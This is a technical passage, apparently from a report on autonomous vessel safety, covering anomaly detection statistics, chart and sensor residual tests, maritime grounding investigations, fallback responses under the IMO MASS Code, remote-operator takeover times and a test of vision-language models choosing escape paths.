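AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a vessel has to use one. The second figure, the false positive rate at 95 percent detection (FPR95), is the share of familiar inputs that set off an alarm when the threshold is set to catch 95 percent of unfamiliar inputs. Many papers use the same abbreviation but set the threshold so that 95 percent of *familiar* inputs pass, and report the share of unfamiliar inputs that go undetected. Under that convention, 5 percent of familiar inputs raise an alarm by definition, or 180 an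 hour at one input a second. An authority comparing two suppliers should check which definition each one used.

A detector with a high AUROC can still have a very high false positive rate. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.95 means a false positive rate of about 25 percent at 95 percent detection. Lowering that rate to 1 percent would require an AUROC of about 0.9975.

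### How many alarms are real

Even a false-alarm rate of 1 percent is high for a monitor that runs all day. For example, if a vessel takes one reading a second, or 3,600 an hour, and 1 percent of ordinary readings set off an alarm, it would have 36 false alarms an hour.

Now suppose that it meets one visible hazard in every 1,000 hours, that the hazard stays in view for 20 readings, and that the detector catches it in 95 percent of them. Over 1,000 hours the vessel has

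- 20 × 0.95 = 19 true alarms
- 3,600,000 × 0.01 = 36,000 false alarms

Only 19 of about 36,019 alarms are true, or roughly one in 1,900. An operator who spent 30 seconds on each alarm would be busy for 18 minutes of every hour and would find a real hazard about once every six months of full-time watches. For half of the alarms to be true, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 190,000 readings.

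The 82 percent precision in the 2025 challenge does not indicate how precise the software would be on a nearly empty river. Most images in such a benchmark contain obstacles, so on the river the software would have far more opportunities for false alarms per real obstacle.

One remedy is to act only on three alarms in a row. If readings were independent, the chance that three ordinary ones would all set off an alarm would be 0.01³, or one in a million, which gives about 3.6 false triple alarms per 1,000 hours. A hazard in view for 20 readings offers 18 sets of three consecutive readings. Each set has a 0.95³, or 86 percent, chance of producing a triple alarm, so the hazard would produce about 15 true ones. The share of alarms that are true would rise from 0.05 percent to about 81 percent. However, one hazard causes many alarms, so counted by event there would be one real event for every 3.6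 false ones. The rule would delay the response by only two seconds, during which a vessel moving at 4.9 metres per second travels about 10 metres.

But readings taken a second apart are nearly identical, so sun glitter that sets off one alarm is still there for the next reading. If each false alarm has a 90 percent chance of being followed by another, the chance of three in a row is 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0081. Requiring three alarms in a row would then reduce false alarms from 36 to 29 an hour, or by only about a fifth.

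Misses also tend to cluster on particular hazards. A detection rate of 95 percent may mean that the detector catches each hazard in 19 readings out of 20, but it could also mean that it always catches 19 hazards and never catches the twentieth, such as a low, dark log. Requiring three alarms in a row does not help detect that log. If waves expose a log in only one reading out of four, the rule makes detection worse, because the detector will never raise three alarms in a row.

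A second reading is better confirmation when it is prone to different errors from the first. For example, a thermal camera is less sensitive than an ordinary camera to sunlight glinting off the water. Looking again from another angle also helps, because a patch of glare moves with the vessel. Both methods take extra time or equipment. The designer also has to measure how often the two readings are wrong together, because multiplying their error rates assumes that the errors are independent.

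### Calibration, and what happens when conditions shift

A detector is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. Out of 200 detections with a confidence of 0.9, about 180 should be real. The expected-loss rule for choosing a manoeuvre depends on calibration, because a planner that receives too low a probability may carry on when it should turn.

Networks are often overconfident. A common correction is to divide all the logits by a temperature before applying softmax. Developers choose the temperature that makes confidence match accuracy on labelled images kept out of training. A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence without changing which class ranks first. The correction becomes less reliable as conditions on the river differ more from those images.

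*Conformal* methods calibrate the alarm threshold instead. For a false alarm rate of at most 1 percent, the procedure could be as follows.

1. Collect 999 ordinary readings that the developers did not use in training.
2. Calculate the unusualness score of each and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Use the 990th score as the threshold, and raise an alarm for any reading above it.

If a new ordinary reading comes from the same conditions, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. Only the top ten places lie above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 10/1,000, or 1 percent. This holds for any scoring method, and the scores need not follow a bell curve. Even a bad detector that misses most hazards would have a false alarm rate of 1 percent.

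To guarantee a 95 percent detection rate in the same way, developers need at least 19 examples of hazards. If they set the threshold just below the lowest of the 19 scores, a new hazard has one chance in 20 of scoring lower and being missed. At one hazard per 1,000 hours, collecting 19 examples would take about 19,000 hours. Twenty readings of the same log in the water count as only one example.

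The guarantee also requires the new reading and the calibration readings to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. Successive video images don't meet this requirement. At one reading a second, 999 readings cover less than 17 minutes, possibly all in the same light and wind. Readings from many days are better, but the 1 percent is then an average over those days, so the rate could be 0.2 percent under cloud and 5 percent in low sun.

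The guarantee on false alarms no longer holds when conditions shift. A threshold set in July may flag 8 percent of ordinary readings in November, when the sun is low. At one reading a second, that is 288 false alarms an hour, which the operator would notice. After a flood, muddy water may make floating wood harder to tell from its surroundings. Hazards then score lower while plain water scores the same, so the system detects fewer hazards, and the operator may not notice because the number of false alarms hasn't changed.

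Separate thresholds for sun, cloud, rain and night restore part of the guarantee if the vessel can identify the current condition and has enough readings for each. Some methods adjust the threshold continuously to hold the false alarm rate at its target. In glare, such a method raises the threshold, which makes the detector less sensitive when the camera is least reliable. If the threshold stays fixed, alarms become more frequent, and the operator can treat the increase as a reason to slow the vessel until the glare passes.

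## Checking the chart and the vessel model against measurements

A moved sandbar can produce a residual, the difference between a predicted and a measured value, even if the sandbar isn't visible in a camera image. The vessel's software can calculate residuals for depth, the vessel's own motion and the positions of buoys.

### Testing a single depth reading

How large a residual has to be before it means anything depends on the usual size of the errors. In an invented example, the predicted depth is 8.0 metres with a standard deviation of 0.4 metres, which covers errors in the survey, the bed and the water level. The echo sounder measures 6.6 metres with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the errors are independent, their variances (the squared standard deviations) add up to 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20, and the test is

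(measured − predicted)² / total variance = (6.6 − 8.0)² / 0.20 = 9.8

If the prediction is sound and the errors follow a bell curve, this value stays below 6.63 for 99 percent of readings. A value of 9.8 or more would occur in about one reading in 570, so the software should raise an alarm.

The test often misses smaller changes. With these errors, the residual has to reach 1.15 metres to cross the threshold, and a bar that raises the bed by 1 metre would produce a residual that large in only about 37 percent of readings. Most of the uncertainty is in the prediction, so even a perfect echo sounder would lower the 1.15 metres only to 1.03.

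A more cautious designer can also end up with fewer alarms. If the designer raises the standard deviation of the prediction to 0.6 metres after a flood, the total variance doubles to 0.40 and the same reading scores 4.9, which is below the threshold. The water is just as shallow, but the prediction is now so uncertain that a shallow reading is consistent with it. The vessel therefore also needs a minimum measured clearance.

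Many navigation programs already run this test, but they use it to discard readings as probable sensor errors, not to check the chart or vessel model. They blend the remaining readings with predictions, giving more weight to whichever has the smaller variance. In the example, discarding the reading would leave the depth estimate at 8.0 metres, and blending it in would give 6.9. If the bar is real, both estimates are less accurate than the raw measurement. A designer who reuses such a program should send the rejected readings to the runtime monitor instead of deleting them.

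### Adding up small residuals

A bed that rises a few centimetres a day may pass the single-reading test for weeks. A *cumulative-sum test* can detect the rise sooner by adding up small residuals that have the same sign.

Suppose a vessel sounds the same spot on every daily passage. (These figures are also invented.) It should not simply compare each sounding with the chart, because the survey's error at that spot is the same every day and would accumulate. Instead, the software compares each sounding, corrected for water level, with the average from the vessel's first few weeks on the route. What remains is day-to-day noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. The software divides each day's loss of depth by 0.2 to get *z*, which is positive when the water is shallower than the average, and updates a running sum:

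new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + z − 0.5)

Subtracting 0.5 each time keeps ordinary noise from building up. The floor of zero stops a run of deep readings from offsetting later shallow ones. The alarm goes off when the sum passes 5.

| Passage | Loss of depth (m) | z | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.08 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
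| 5 | 0.28 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 7 | 0.34 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 8 | 0.24 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| 9 | 0.40 | 2.0 | 5.1 |

The sum exceeds 5 on the ninth passage. The largest single value of z is 2.0, whose square is 4.0, so the single-reading test would still not have raised an alarm.

If the bed doesn't change and the readings are independent, these settings give a false alarm about once in 940 readings, or every two and a half years at one passage a day. If the bed rises by 0.2 metres and stays there, the alarm comes after about ten passages on average. The single-reading test would take about 17 passages and would give a false alarm every 100 readings. The settings don't suit a faster monitor, because at one reading a second they would give a false alarm about every 16 minutes.

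A cumulative sum can't distinguish a rising bed from any other steady error. If someone knocks the river gauge so that it reads 0.2 metres high, the alarm will also go off after about ten passages. The baseline should stay fixed until there is a new survey. If the software keeps averaging in new soundings, the baseline will gradually shift with the shoaling the alarm is supposed to detect.

There is little evidence for the method on vessels, and trials with depth soundings from autonomous vessels are hard to find. *Digital Twin-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Vessels* (Isaku, Sartaj and Ali, 2025) describes earlier work by Banerjee and colleagues, who applied a cumulative sum to errors in predicting the paths of road vehicles.

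Such a record still has a clear use. On 10 June 2025 the tug *Sea Pelican* was moving a barge out of a side channel in Port Adelaide when it swung wide and holed its hull on a sandbar. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) found that the masters on board did not know accurately where the encroaching sandbank ended or how much it had narrowed the channel, according to MarineLink's *Tug Grounding Highlights Importance of Planning* (2026). A map of where recent soundings were shallower than the chart would have given them some of that knowledge, if vessels had passed close enough to the bank to measure it.

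### What else could explain a residual

A residual shows that something in the calculation is wrong but doesn't identify the cause. The bed may have moved, but a wrong water level, a wrong position or a faulty sounder can produce the same residual. So can a school of fish or a cloud of bubbles, if the sounder takes their echo for the bottom. Each cause affects the residual differently as the vessel moves, and for each one, a second measurement helps to confirm it or rule it out.

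| Explanation | How the residual behaves | Second measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Moved bed | Stays at one place on the map, at any state of the tide | Another pass, or another vessel's soundings there |
| Wrong water level | About the same everywhere, over rock as well as sand | A second gauge, or the height of the vessel's satellite antenna |
| Wrong position | Large over slopes, close to zero over a flat bottom | Radar distance to a fixed structure |
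| Faulty sounder | Starts at a particular time and follows the vessel | A second sounder |
| Fish or bubbles | Jumps about and soon disappears | A different sound frequency, or the next few pulses |

The residual in the first example is 1.4 metres. If the charted bottom slopes by 1 metre in 50, the position would have to be wrong by 70 metres to explain it. The radar distance to a beacon agrees with the satellite position to within 5 metres, and an error of that size would change the charted depth by at most 0.1 metres. The height of the satellite antenna puts the water level within 0.1 metres of the prediction. A second sounder on another frequency also reads 6.6 metres, and both readings are unchanged twenty seconds later, which makes fish unlikely. Given these checks, the bed has probably moved.

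The same residual on a steep bank would be much harder to interpret. Where the bottom drops 1 metre in every 5, a position error of 7 metres would account for all of it. A vessel can therefore check its chart best over flat ground and its position best over slopes.

A second measurement is a weaker check if it shares a fault with the first. Two sounders under the same hull may both fail to detect the bottom when the propellers go astern and push bubbles beneath them. A fault in a satellite receiver that supplies both the vessel's position and its water level can corrupt two rows of the table. Working ships have such faults. ATSB's *Marine investigation reports* lists an investigation into a position display error involving the ferry *Spirit of Tasmania 1* on 15 October 2026.

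Several causes can also occur together, especially after a flood, so no single check will account for the whole residual in those cases. Until the checks are complete, it is safest to assume the shallowest plausible depth.

### Predicting the vessel's own motion

The same comparison works for the vessel's movement. A model of the hull predicts speed and rate of turn from the rudder and engine settings, and a difference between the predicted and measured values may point to a current, a fouled propeller or a faulty sensor.

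People make this comparison by judgement, and can find it hard. On 27 December 2025, the cruise ship *Coral Adventurer* slowed to 3.8 knots during a hard turn off Papua New Guinea. According to MarineLink's *ATSB Releases Preliminary Report on Coral Adventurer Grounding*, the chief mate attributed the loss of speed to a strong current and increased thrust. The ship was soon making about 8 knots, 2.5 knots faster than planned. Its next turn went wide, and it grounded on a reef. A hard turn slows a ship even without a current. A vessel model could have calculated how much of the slowdown came from the turn, so that only the rest would be attributed to the current.

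Isaku and colleagues built ODDIT, a detector for unusual vessel motion. It uses a *digital twin*, a software model that runs alongside the vessel and receives the same data. A recurrent neural network, which is designed for sequences, predicts the next 60 seconds of motion from the last 60 seconds of motion and control settings. An autoencoder then compresses and rebuilds each predicted state, much as a reconstruction monitor does with images. The researchers trained both networks only on normal voyages. ODDIT flags a state as out-of-distribution if its reconstruction error is more than three standard deviations above the training average. Because it checks predicted states, it can in principle raise the alarm up to a minute ahead.

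The researchers compared ODDIT with two simpler methods that use the same predictions but directly test the residual, which is how far each prediction is from the vessel's true state. DTM-R measures the residual as root-mean-square error, and DTM-E measures it as Euclidean (straight-line) distance.

All the tests took place in simulation. The five vessels were a 160-metre cargo ship called the Mariner, a 175-metre container ship, a small uncrewed surface craft called the Otter and two underwater vehicles, the Remus 100 and the NPS AUV. They followed a series of waypoints or zigzagged, with the rudder switching sides each time the heading had changed by a set angle. At a random moment, the researchers introduced one of three disturbances for two minutes:

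- random noise in the position readings
- rudder angles of 40 to 50 degrees, where training had covered 10 to 30
- an ocean current of 0.65 metres per second instead of 0.5

Not every simulated vessel could do every test. The false alarm rates below are for a threshold that catches 95 percent of abnormal states.

| Disturbance | Vessels | AUROC | False alarm rate | Against DTM-R | Against DTM-E |
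|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position noise | 4 | 0.943 to 0.996 | 0.7 to 17 percent | Better on all four | Better on three, slightly worse on the Remus 100 |
| Extreme rudder | 3 | 0.919 to 0.992 | 3 to 35 percent | Better on two, worse on the Remus 100 | Better on all three |
| Stronger current | 3 | 0.999 or higher | Below 0.3 percent | No significant difference | Better on all three |

Performance varied most in the rudder tests. The Mariner's false alarm rate was 35 percent when it zigzagged with a normal rudder angle of 30 degrees, compared with 1 percent at 15 degrees, because a sharp but normal turn resembles a disturbed one. The Remus 100, by contrast, did worst at 10 degrees, possibly because most of its training data came from larger angles. With position noise, the Mariner again had the most false alarms. Isaku and colleagues suggest that noise during a change of waypoint can look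 like ordinary steering.

The near-perfect scores for current are probably a poor guide to performance on a river. The training voyages all had a current close to 0.5 metres per second, so the test design made 0.65 abnormal. In a tidal river the current changes by more than this 0.15 difference within an hour, and a detector trained there would have to accept both values as normal. The paper also lists current speed among ODDIT's control inputs, so the detector may have received the altered value directly.

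The comparison with the simpler methods is also puzzling. In the paper's formulas, the root-mean-square error is the Euclidean distance divided by a constant. With thresholds set by the same rule, DTM-R and DTM-E should therefore flag the same states, yet the paper reports large differences between them. The two methods must have differed in some way the formulas don't show, which makes ODDIT's margin over either hard to interpret.

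ODDIT flags unusual states of the vessel, not objects under the water. Its inputs are speeds, rates of turn, angles and control settings, which a trunk floating 50 metres ahead does not change. A shoal might change them shortly before contact, since a hull in very shallow water sinks lower, slows down and steers sluggishly. Isaku and colleagues did not test for this, and by the time the effect was strong, there would be little water left under the hull.

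### Matching the camera view to the chart

Buoys allow a similar check above the surface. The chart gives each buoy's position, so software can calculate where the buoy should appear in the camera image.

The simplest method draws a line from the camera through a buoy detected in the image to the water surface, then finds the charted buoy nearest that point. This method is very sensitive to the camera's tilt. For example, if a camera is 3 metres above the water, a buoy 200 metres away appears less than 1 degree below the horizon. An error of half a degree in the tilt would put the buoy at 126 or 479 metres, depending on the direction of the error.

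Kreis and Kiefer (2025), in *Real-Time Fusion of Visual and Chart Data for Enhanced Maritime Vision*, trained a network to match charted buoys to camera images directly. For each charted buoy that might be in view, the network receives the buoy's distance and bearing along with the image. It returns a box around the buoy and a probability that the buoy is visible. The training images came from video they recorded from rented boats along the US east coast. On a separate test video, the best version reached an F1 score of 0.89, against 0.53 for the line-drawing method and 0.86 for a detector that also estimates distance. It processed about 23 images a second on an older graphics card. A single test video is limited evidence, and the system was designed to label buoys for a person at the helm, not to find errors in the chart.

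A monitor could use the pattern of mismatches to work out what is wrong. If every buoy appears 5 degrees to the left of its predicted bearing, the vessel's heading sensor is probably wrong. If nearby buoys are off by much more than distant ones, the error is more likely to be in the vessel's estimated position. If only one buoy is out of place, it may have dragged its anchor, or the authorities may have moved it because the channel moved, as the Coast Guard did at Hatteras Inlet. In both cases, the vessel should be wary of the old route between the buoys.

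Failing to detect a charted buoy is weaker evidence. The best network found 88 percent of the charted buoys that were visible, so it would miss about one in eight in an image, and a passing ship or glare can hide others. Failing to detect the buoy from several different positions would be stronger evidence that it is missing.

The existing system would need changes before it could do this job. Kreis and Kiefer found that all the methods had difficulty matching a buoy whose charted position was wrong, especially at close range, where the same displacement produces a larger angular error. A buoy that has moved 30 metres sideways is off by about 6 degrees when the vessel is 300 metres away, but by 27 degrees at 60 metres. Matching is therefore least reliable where the displacement is easiest to measure. The researchers also trained the network to ignore buoys that are not on the chart. This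 avoids false labels on the helm display, but a monitor should keep these detections because a row of uncharted buoys may be the first sign of a newly marked channel.

Everything visible from a vessel can match the chart even when the channel has filled with sand, because the buoys may not have moved. At night there may be nothing visible to compare with the chart. In the last minutes before the *Coral Adventurer* grounded, the chief mate could not relate the dark coastline to the electronic chart, and there were no lights or navigational aids ashore. A system relying on an ordinary camera would have had the same difficulty.

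### The grounding of the *Nuyina*

On 13 October 2025 the Australian icebreaker and research ship *Nuyina* ran aground off Heard Island in the Southern Ocean while a sonar on board was measuring the shallow water beneath it. The ship was carrying 37 crew and 85 expeditioners. This account comes from ATSB's *Grounding of RSV Nuyina* (2026), a preliminary report that makes no findings.

The ship had spent the previous night mapping the seabed with a multibeam echo sounder, which measures a wide strip of the bottom with each pulse. The sounder was mounted in a drop keel, a retractable fin that on the day of the accident extended 0.75 metres below the ship's draught of 9 metres. A separate display on the bridge showed the depths, but the sounder system could not send them to the electronic chart or use them to trigger navigational alarms.

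The navigational echo sounders, the crew's normal source of depths, were off because they interfere with the scientific instruments. The ship's operating manual required an echo sounder to be running at all times, but its science manual required the navigational sounders to be off during scientific measurements. The crew could follow both only if the scientific sounder counted as the running echo sounder, and it was not approved for navigation.

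The chart was poor. Its soundings near the site came from passing ships in 1948 and 1990 and from a fuller survey in 1999. The area was in zone of confidence D, the lowest assessed category. Large stretches along the coast had no depths and were marked "unsurveyed".

At about 14:30 the voyage leader, who ran the expedition, asked the master to move the ship roughly five nautical miles north-west along the coast. Staying close to shore would suit the drone flights under way, but the voyage leader stressed that the team could bring the drones back if the ship needed to go farther out. The master drew a route at a planning station at the back of the bridge, ran the software's route check and activated the route.

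At 14:56 the master told the second officer to switch to manual control, and they agreed on a speed of 5 knots. But the new route did not appear on the forward chart display. While the master tried to fix this, the second officer steered along a 321-degree bearing line left on the screen from the morning's manoeuvres. The line ran in a similar direction to the route and took the ship between the unsurveyed area and a charted bank with 21 metres of water over it.

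At 15:00 the acoustics operator phoned the bridge to confirm that the sonar displays there were showing the correct information. They showed a depth of 15 metres. The master asked for some changes to the layout of the screens and ended the call at 15:02. The master then ordered the engines dead slow ahead and immediately afterwards ordered them stopped. At 15:03 the master ordered dead slow astern. At about the same time the operator saw a depth of 13 metres, which left 3.25 metres under the drop keel, and phoned again to warn the bridge. The master answered that the ship was already going astern. The drop keel then struck the seabed, followed by the hull.

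Some news coverage describes the first call as a warning. For example, The Maritime Executive's *Switched off navigation sounders a factor in Nuyina grounding says ATSB* says the operator phoned to advise of the 15-metre depth. In ATSB's account, the first call was about the displays, and the operator warned of shallow water only in the second.

The grounding badly damaged the drop keel and its instruments but only scratched the hull, and the ship continued its voyage. The operator and the Australian Antarctic Division at first described the grounding as light contact with the seabed (gCaptain, 2026).

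The first call lasted two minutes, in which a ship at 5 knots covers about 300 metres. An alarm set at 20 metres on the multibeam depths would have sounded before the call ended, and possibly before it began. Nobody would have had to notice a number on a secondary screen while sorting out a missing route and a telephone query. Whether the alarm would have prevented the grounding depends on how quickly the depth changed and how the crew responded, and the preliminary report does not establish either.

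A residual test would have been less dependable here. If the bank's 21 metres stands in for the predicted depth and the tide is ignored, the reading of 15 metres gives a residual of 6 metres. If the chart had met the limits for category C, its standard deviation at that depth would have been about 1.6 metres and the test value about 15, well above the threshold of 6.63. But category D sets no accuracy limits. The standard deviation could quite possibly have been above 2.3 metres, and the same residual would then have passed as normal. Where the chart is this uncertain, a fixed limit on measured depth is the better safeguard.

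An autonomous vessel could fail to respond to shallow water that its own survey sonar has measured if the sonar writes its depths to a log that the planner never reads. Designers can test for this by feeding a false shallow reading into each depth sensor in turn and checking that the vessel slows down.

In June 2026, the ATSB's web page on the case, *Grounding of RSV Nuyina, off Heard Island* (2026), still described the investigation as continuing, and no final report appears to have come out by early December. The ship's managers and the Antarctic Division have already written a risk assessment for poorly charted waters, changed the master's standing orders to give priority to the navigational echo sounders, and reviewed their passage planning, including what to do when the electronic chart malfunctions. They are also gathering multibeam data to find safe corridors around the island. None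 of the listed actions connects the multibeam depths to the electronic chart or its alarms.

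## Choosing a response when the case is not recognised

A monitor can raise an alarm without showing what is wrong. A sonar echo may come from a trunk or a patch of weed, and the vessel has to act before anyone knows which. A driverless car in this position can usually brake and wait, but a vessel often can't. (The figures in the worked examples below are invented.)

### Why stopping is not always safe

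A ship that stops its engines moves with the water. In a current of 1.5 metres per second it drifts 90 metres a minute, and wind also pushes a high-sided hull sideways. The ship loses its steering before it comes to rest (the *Akademik Ioffe* needed about 8 knots to steer). A ship that stops for a suspected bar may therefore drift onto it sideways.

A stopped ship can also be a hazard to others. In a narrow channel it may leave no room to pass, and a loaded ship half a kilometre behind may be unable to stop in time. *Foundation models on the bridge* rejects the assumption, common in robotics, that a machine can freeze and wait for help, because stopping on the water is not always possible and can add to the risk.

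### Six possible responses

| Response | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Enough speed left to steer, no ship close behind | A following current carries the vessel on, or it stops answering the rudder |
| Hold position | Thrusters stronger than the current and wind, a correct position | Debris jams a thruster, or a position error lets the vessel creep towards the hazard |
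| Retrace the measured track | Room to turn or good control astern, little fall in the tide | The stern swings over unmeasured water, or a following ship is in the way |
| Anchor | A bottom that holds, room to swing, low speed | The anchor drags, or catches on a cable or sunken tree |
| Leave the channel | Recent depth measurements outside it | The vessel grounds in shallower water that surveyors seldom visit |
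| Call a remote operator | A working link, enough time, clear information | The operator takes control too late or misreads the situation |

Slowing down is usually the best first step because it keeps the other responses available. At 2 metres per second a vessel can still turn, and it can stop or anchor much sooner than at 5.

To hold position, a vessel must match the force of the current on its hull, which grows with the square of the current's speed. Holding against a current of 3 metres per second therefore takes four times the thrust needed at 1.5. A current from the side pushes on the whole length of the hull, and a cargo vessel with one propeller and a rudder can do little to resist it. Such a vessel can hold position only by pointing into the current, and it may have to turn in the channel first.

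The great advantage of the track behind the vessel is that the hull has just passed along it without touching anything, but the tide may have fallen since. If the sounder measured 1.2 metres of clearance 40 minutes ago and the water has been falling at 0.6 metres an hour, 0.8 metres are left. The proven strip is also only as wide as the hull. A vessel 60 metres long and 10 metres wide sweeps an area at least 60 metres across when it turns round, and most of that area is unmeasured. Going astern keeps the vessel in the strip, though many ships steer badly that way. Drifting tree trunks can still enter the track.

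An anchored vessel swings around its anchor. With 40 metres of chain out, the stern of the same 60-metre vessel can reach almost 100 metres from the anchor. When the tide turns, the vessel may swing onto the bar it stopped to avoid. The international collision regulations also require vessels, if circumstances allow, to avoid anchoring in a narrow channel.

A vessel may also try to go round the hazard. Plonski, Vander Hook and colleagues (2015), in *Navigation Around an Unknown Obstacle for Autonomous Surface Vehicles*, studied a robotic boat whose forward-facing sonar detects a nearby obstacle but not its size. They compared the boat's path with the best path possible if the obstacle's shape were known, and ran field experiments. In a simple version of the problem, a boat looks for the end of a wall, which may be to the left or the right. If it searches each way in turn and doubles the distance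 each time, it may travel up to nine times the distance to the nearer end. That is acceptable for a small boat in a harbour, but a cargo vessel facing a bar that may cross the whole channel would be searching in the water about which it has the least information.

### Fallback and oversight in the MASS Code

The IMO's chapter on system design describes a fallback state as continued operation "at a reduced performance level", so the ship does not have to stop. Designers must define in advance how the ship enters the state, stays in it safely and recovers from it, and testers must be able to test all three. Until the ship is back within its envelope, the response should avoid harm to people, other ships, infrastructure and the marine environment. The fallback state itself should not create an intolerable risk.

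Depending on the risk assessment, a vessel should have more than one independent fallback state available throughout normal operation. Holding position and retracing the track are not independent, since both rely on the propellers and usually on the same satellite receiver. Anchoring is a better backup for either, if the crew or software can release the anchor without main power.

The "at any time" condition is hard to meet on a river. In a long, narrow reach with a following current, a vessel may be unable to turn, hold or anchor. Before each stretch, the planner should therefore check which fallback states will be available there, and the vessel should wait outside if there are too few. If the vessel leaves its envelope and cannot enter a fallback state, the IMO calls for an alert, and a deviation beyond the fallback state should activate a contingency plan. If a log jams the thruster of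 a vessel that is holding position, the plan might be to drop the anchor, warn nearby traffic by radio and call a tug.

An unexplained alarm is hard to place in this scheme, because a doubtful echo does not prove that the ship can no longer stay within its envelope. A designer can solve this by treating the alarm as a degraded state inside the envelope, with a lower speed limit. The ship would then enter a fallback state only if the doubt persisted or a second measurement confirmed the hazard.

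The need for the master's approval can also limit the response, because the navigation system may not modify the voyage plan without it, and retracing a kilometre of track or leaving the channel is arguably a modification. The simplest solution is to include escape routes and waiting places in the plan that the master approves before departure. Avoiding action must also be timely and not lead to another situation with intolerable risk, which rules out an emergency stop in front of a tanker.

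The IMO wants crew and remote operators to be able to understand the system's outputs, supervise it and intervene. They should "always be able and prepared to take over", with ample time and enough information to understand the situation first. One human master, on board or ashore, is responsible for the ship at any given time. The override has to be simple to use, independent of the systems it controls and able to give control immediately. A switch can meet that last requirement without ensuring that the person using it is ready to take over.

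### Whether a remote operator can help in time

Most evidence on takeover times comes from simulators and surveys. *Foundation models on the bridge* cites first experiments on highly automated inland vessels, which suggest that takeovers can be expected to last more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues report much longer times in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*. They asked 47 master mariners about occasions when a junior officer had called them to the bridge of a ship that, from the master's point of view, had been running itself until then.

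The masters estimated that they needed an average of 2.9 minutes to reach the bridge and understand the situation in an emergency, and 6.1 minutes in routine cases. The longest emergency estimate was 10 minutes. Experience made no difference to the estimates. In their most stressful cases the masters had an average of 8.1 minutes to act, so most calls presumably came early enough. These figures are recollections from a small sample, and the estimates of time needed include the walk to the bridge, which an operator already at a desk would not have to make.

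The earlier stopping example left about four seconds before braking, so even 20 seconds is too long. The distances below use the same braking rate and margin.

| Time before the operator acts | Warning distance needed at 4.9 m/s | If the vessel is already down to 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 198 m | 58 m |
| 2.9 minutes | 953 m | 289 m |

An operator cannot intervene in time when a tree trunk appears 44 metres away, but may well help with a depth residual that has grown over several passages, or decide whether a vessel safely holding position should continue.

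Measurements of the delay between vessels and remote operations centres are hard to find. A two-second delay would add only about 10 metres to the distances in the middle column, so it matters less than the time a person needs to understand the situation. It would, however, make close manoeuvring by joystick difficult. Losing the link altogether is worse. In a study of remote inland navigation, the Dutch maritime research institute MARIN concludes that total loss of the connection remains a critical concern unless proven otherwise. It wants a competent operator to remain in the wheelhouse unless the vessel has a reliable fallback, such as an autonomous mode that can keep a safe position or track.

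The number of ships per operator matters too. In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) put 32 participants through simulated emergencies. Participants performed worse when they supervised three vessels instead of one, had 20 seconds to respond instead of 60, or had no decision support system. Monitoring passively for 30 minutes instead of five affected boredom but had only minor effects on performance. Real watches last hours, so the experiment can't rule out a larger effect.

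There is still a good case for human oversight in situations that no designer listed, because a person can radio the pilot station, ask the ship ahead what depth it found, or realise that people waving on the bank are trying to warn the vessel. The survey by Wróbel and colleagues also suggests that much depends on how the person learns of the problem. In the most stressful cases, 27 of 37 masters rated the handover by the officer on watch as effective, but only 18 rated the bridge alarms that way, and an operator ashore may have only the alarms.

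Operators may also lose the skills they are needed for. In *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, Porathe expects that one person will oversee several ships on long ocean transits, seldom intervene, and so lose skills and "ship sense". If a bar has moved, the operator also cannot see it any better than the software can.

How to settle this disagreement depends largely on how long the vessel can keep itself safe. A three-minute takeover is acceptable if the vessel can hold position for ten minutes, but if it has only 20 seconds, human oversight offers little protection. An operator can avoid some of these emergencies by taking control beforehand. The IMO allows the mode of operation to change between phases of a voyage, under criteria set out in the concept of operations. A company could therefore schedule remote control for every crossing of a shifting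 bar, so that the operator is already watching the depth before the first alarm.

### Letting a vision-language model choose

Until the operator is ready, the vessel needs to take a sensible action. *Foundation models on the bridge* tests whether a vision-language model, which takes images and text and replies in text, can choose that action. A segmentation network first marks the water in a single camera image. Software then draws up to 15 short, straight paths across the water and numbers them, with 0 for holding position. The model describes the hazard in a few words and picks a number. If the reply is late or invalid, the vessel holds position.

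The researchers used 40 scenes from a sheltered harbour. Ten showed the flag that warns of divers, and ten showed a person in the water. For the other 20, an image generator added a fire or a sign such as "keep out" to photographs. At least 11 people marked the acceptable choices and the best one for each scene. A choice counted as acceptable if at least 60 percent of these people accepted it, and a scene could have up to three best choices.

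| Method | Acceptable choice | Best choice | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, low reasoning setting | 68 percent | 48 percent | 16 s |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning setting | 60 percent | 40 percent | 7 s |
| Always hold position | 45 percent | 38 percent | None |
| Always take the path farthest to starboard | 50 percent | 13 percent | None |

Each model's choice is the majority of its three replies to the same image. The better model beat both simple rules, but its lead may be smaller than the table suggests. With only 40 scenes, the 95 percent interval around its 68 percent score is 52 to 80 percent, which overlaps the interval for the starboard rule. The researchers also picked this model as the best of about twenty models and settings on the same scenes, so some of its lead may be luck. The simple rules were also weak baselines, since a real collision-avoidance system would use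 radar and track other vessels.

The models described a scene better than they chose a path. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5 at its highest setting scored 0.87 for its descriptions and took 59 seconds, while the older GPT-4.1 scored 0.83 and took 6 seconds. GPT-5 also graded the replies, without being told which model had written each one. The mistakes were concentrated on small, inconspicuous objects. The lowest-scoring quarter of all replies included 64 percent of those about the diver flag and 1 percent of those about fires. Models mistook flags and distant swimmers for buoys. Some gave sensible-sounding advice, such as to keep clear, without recognising the hazard, and this could mislead an operator into trusting them.

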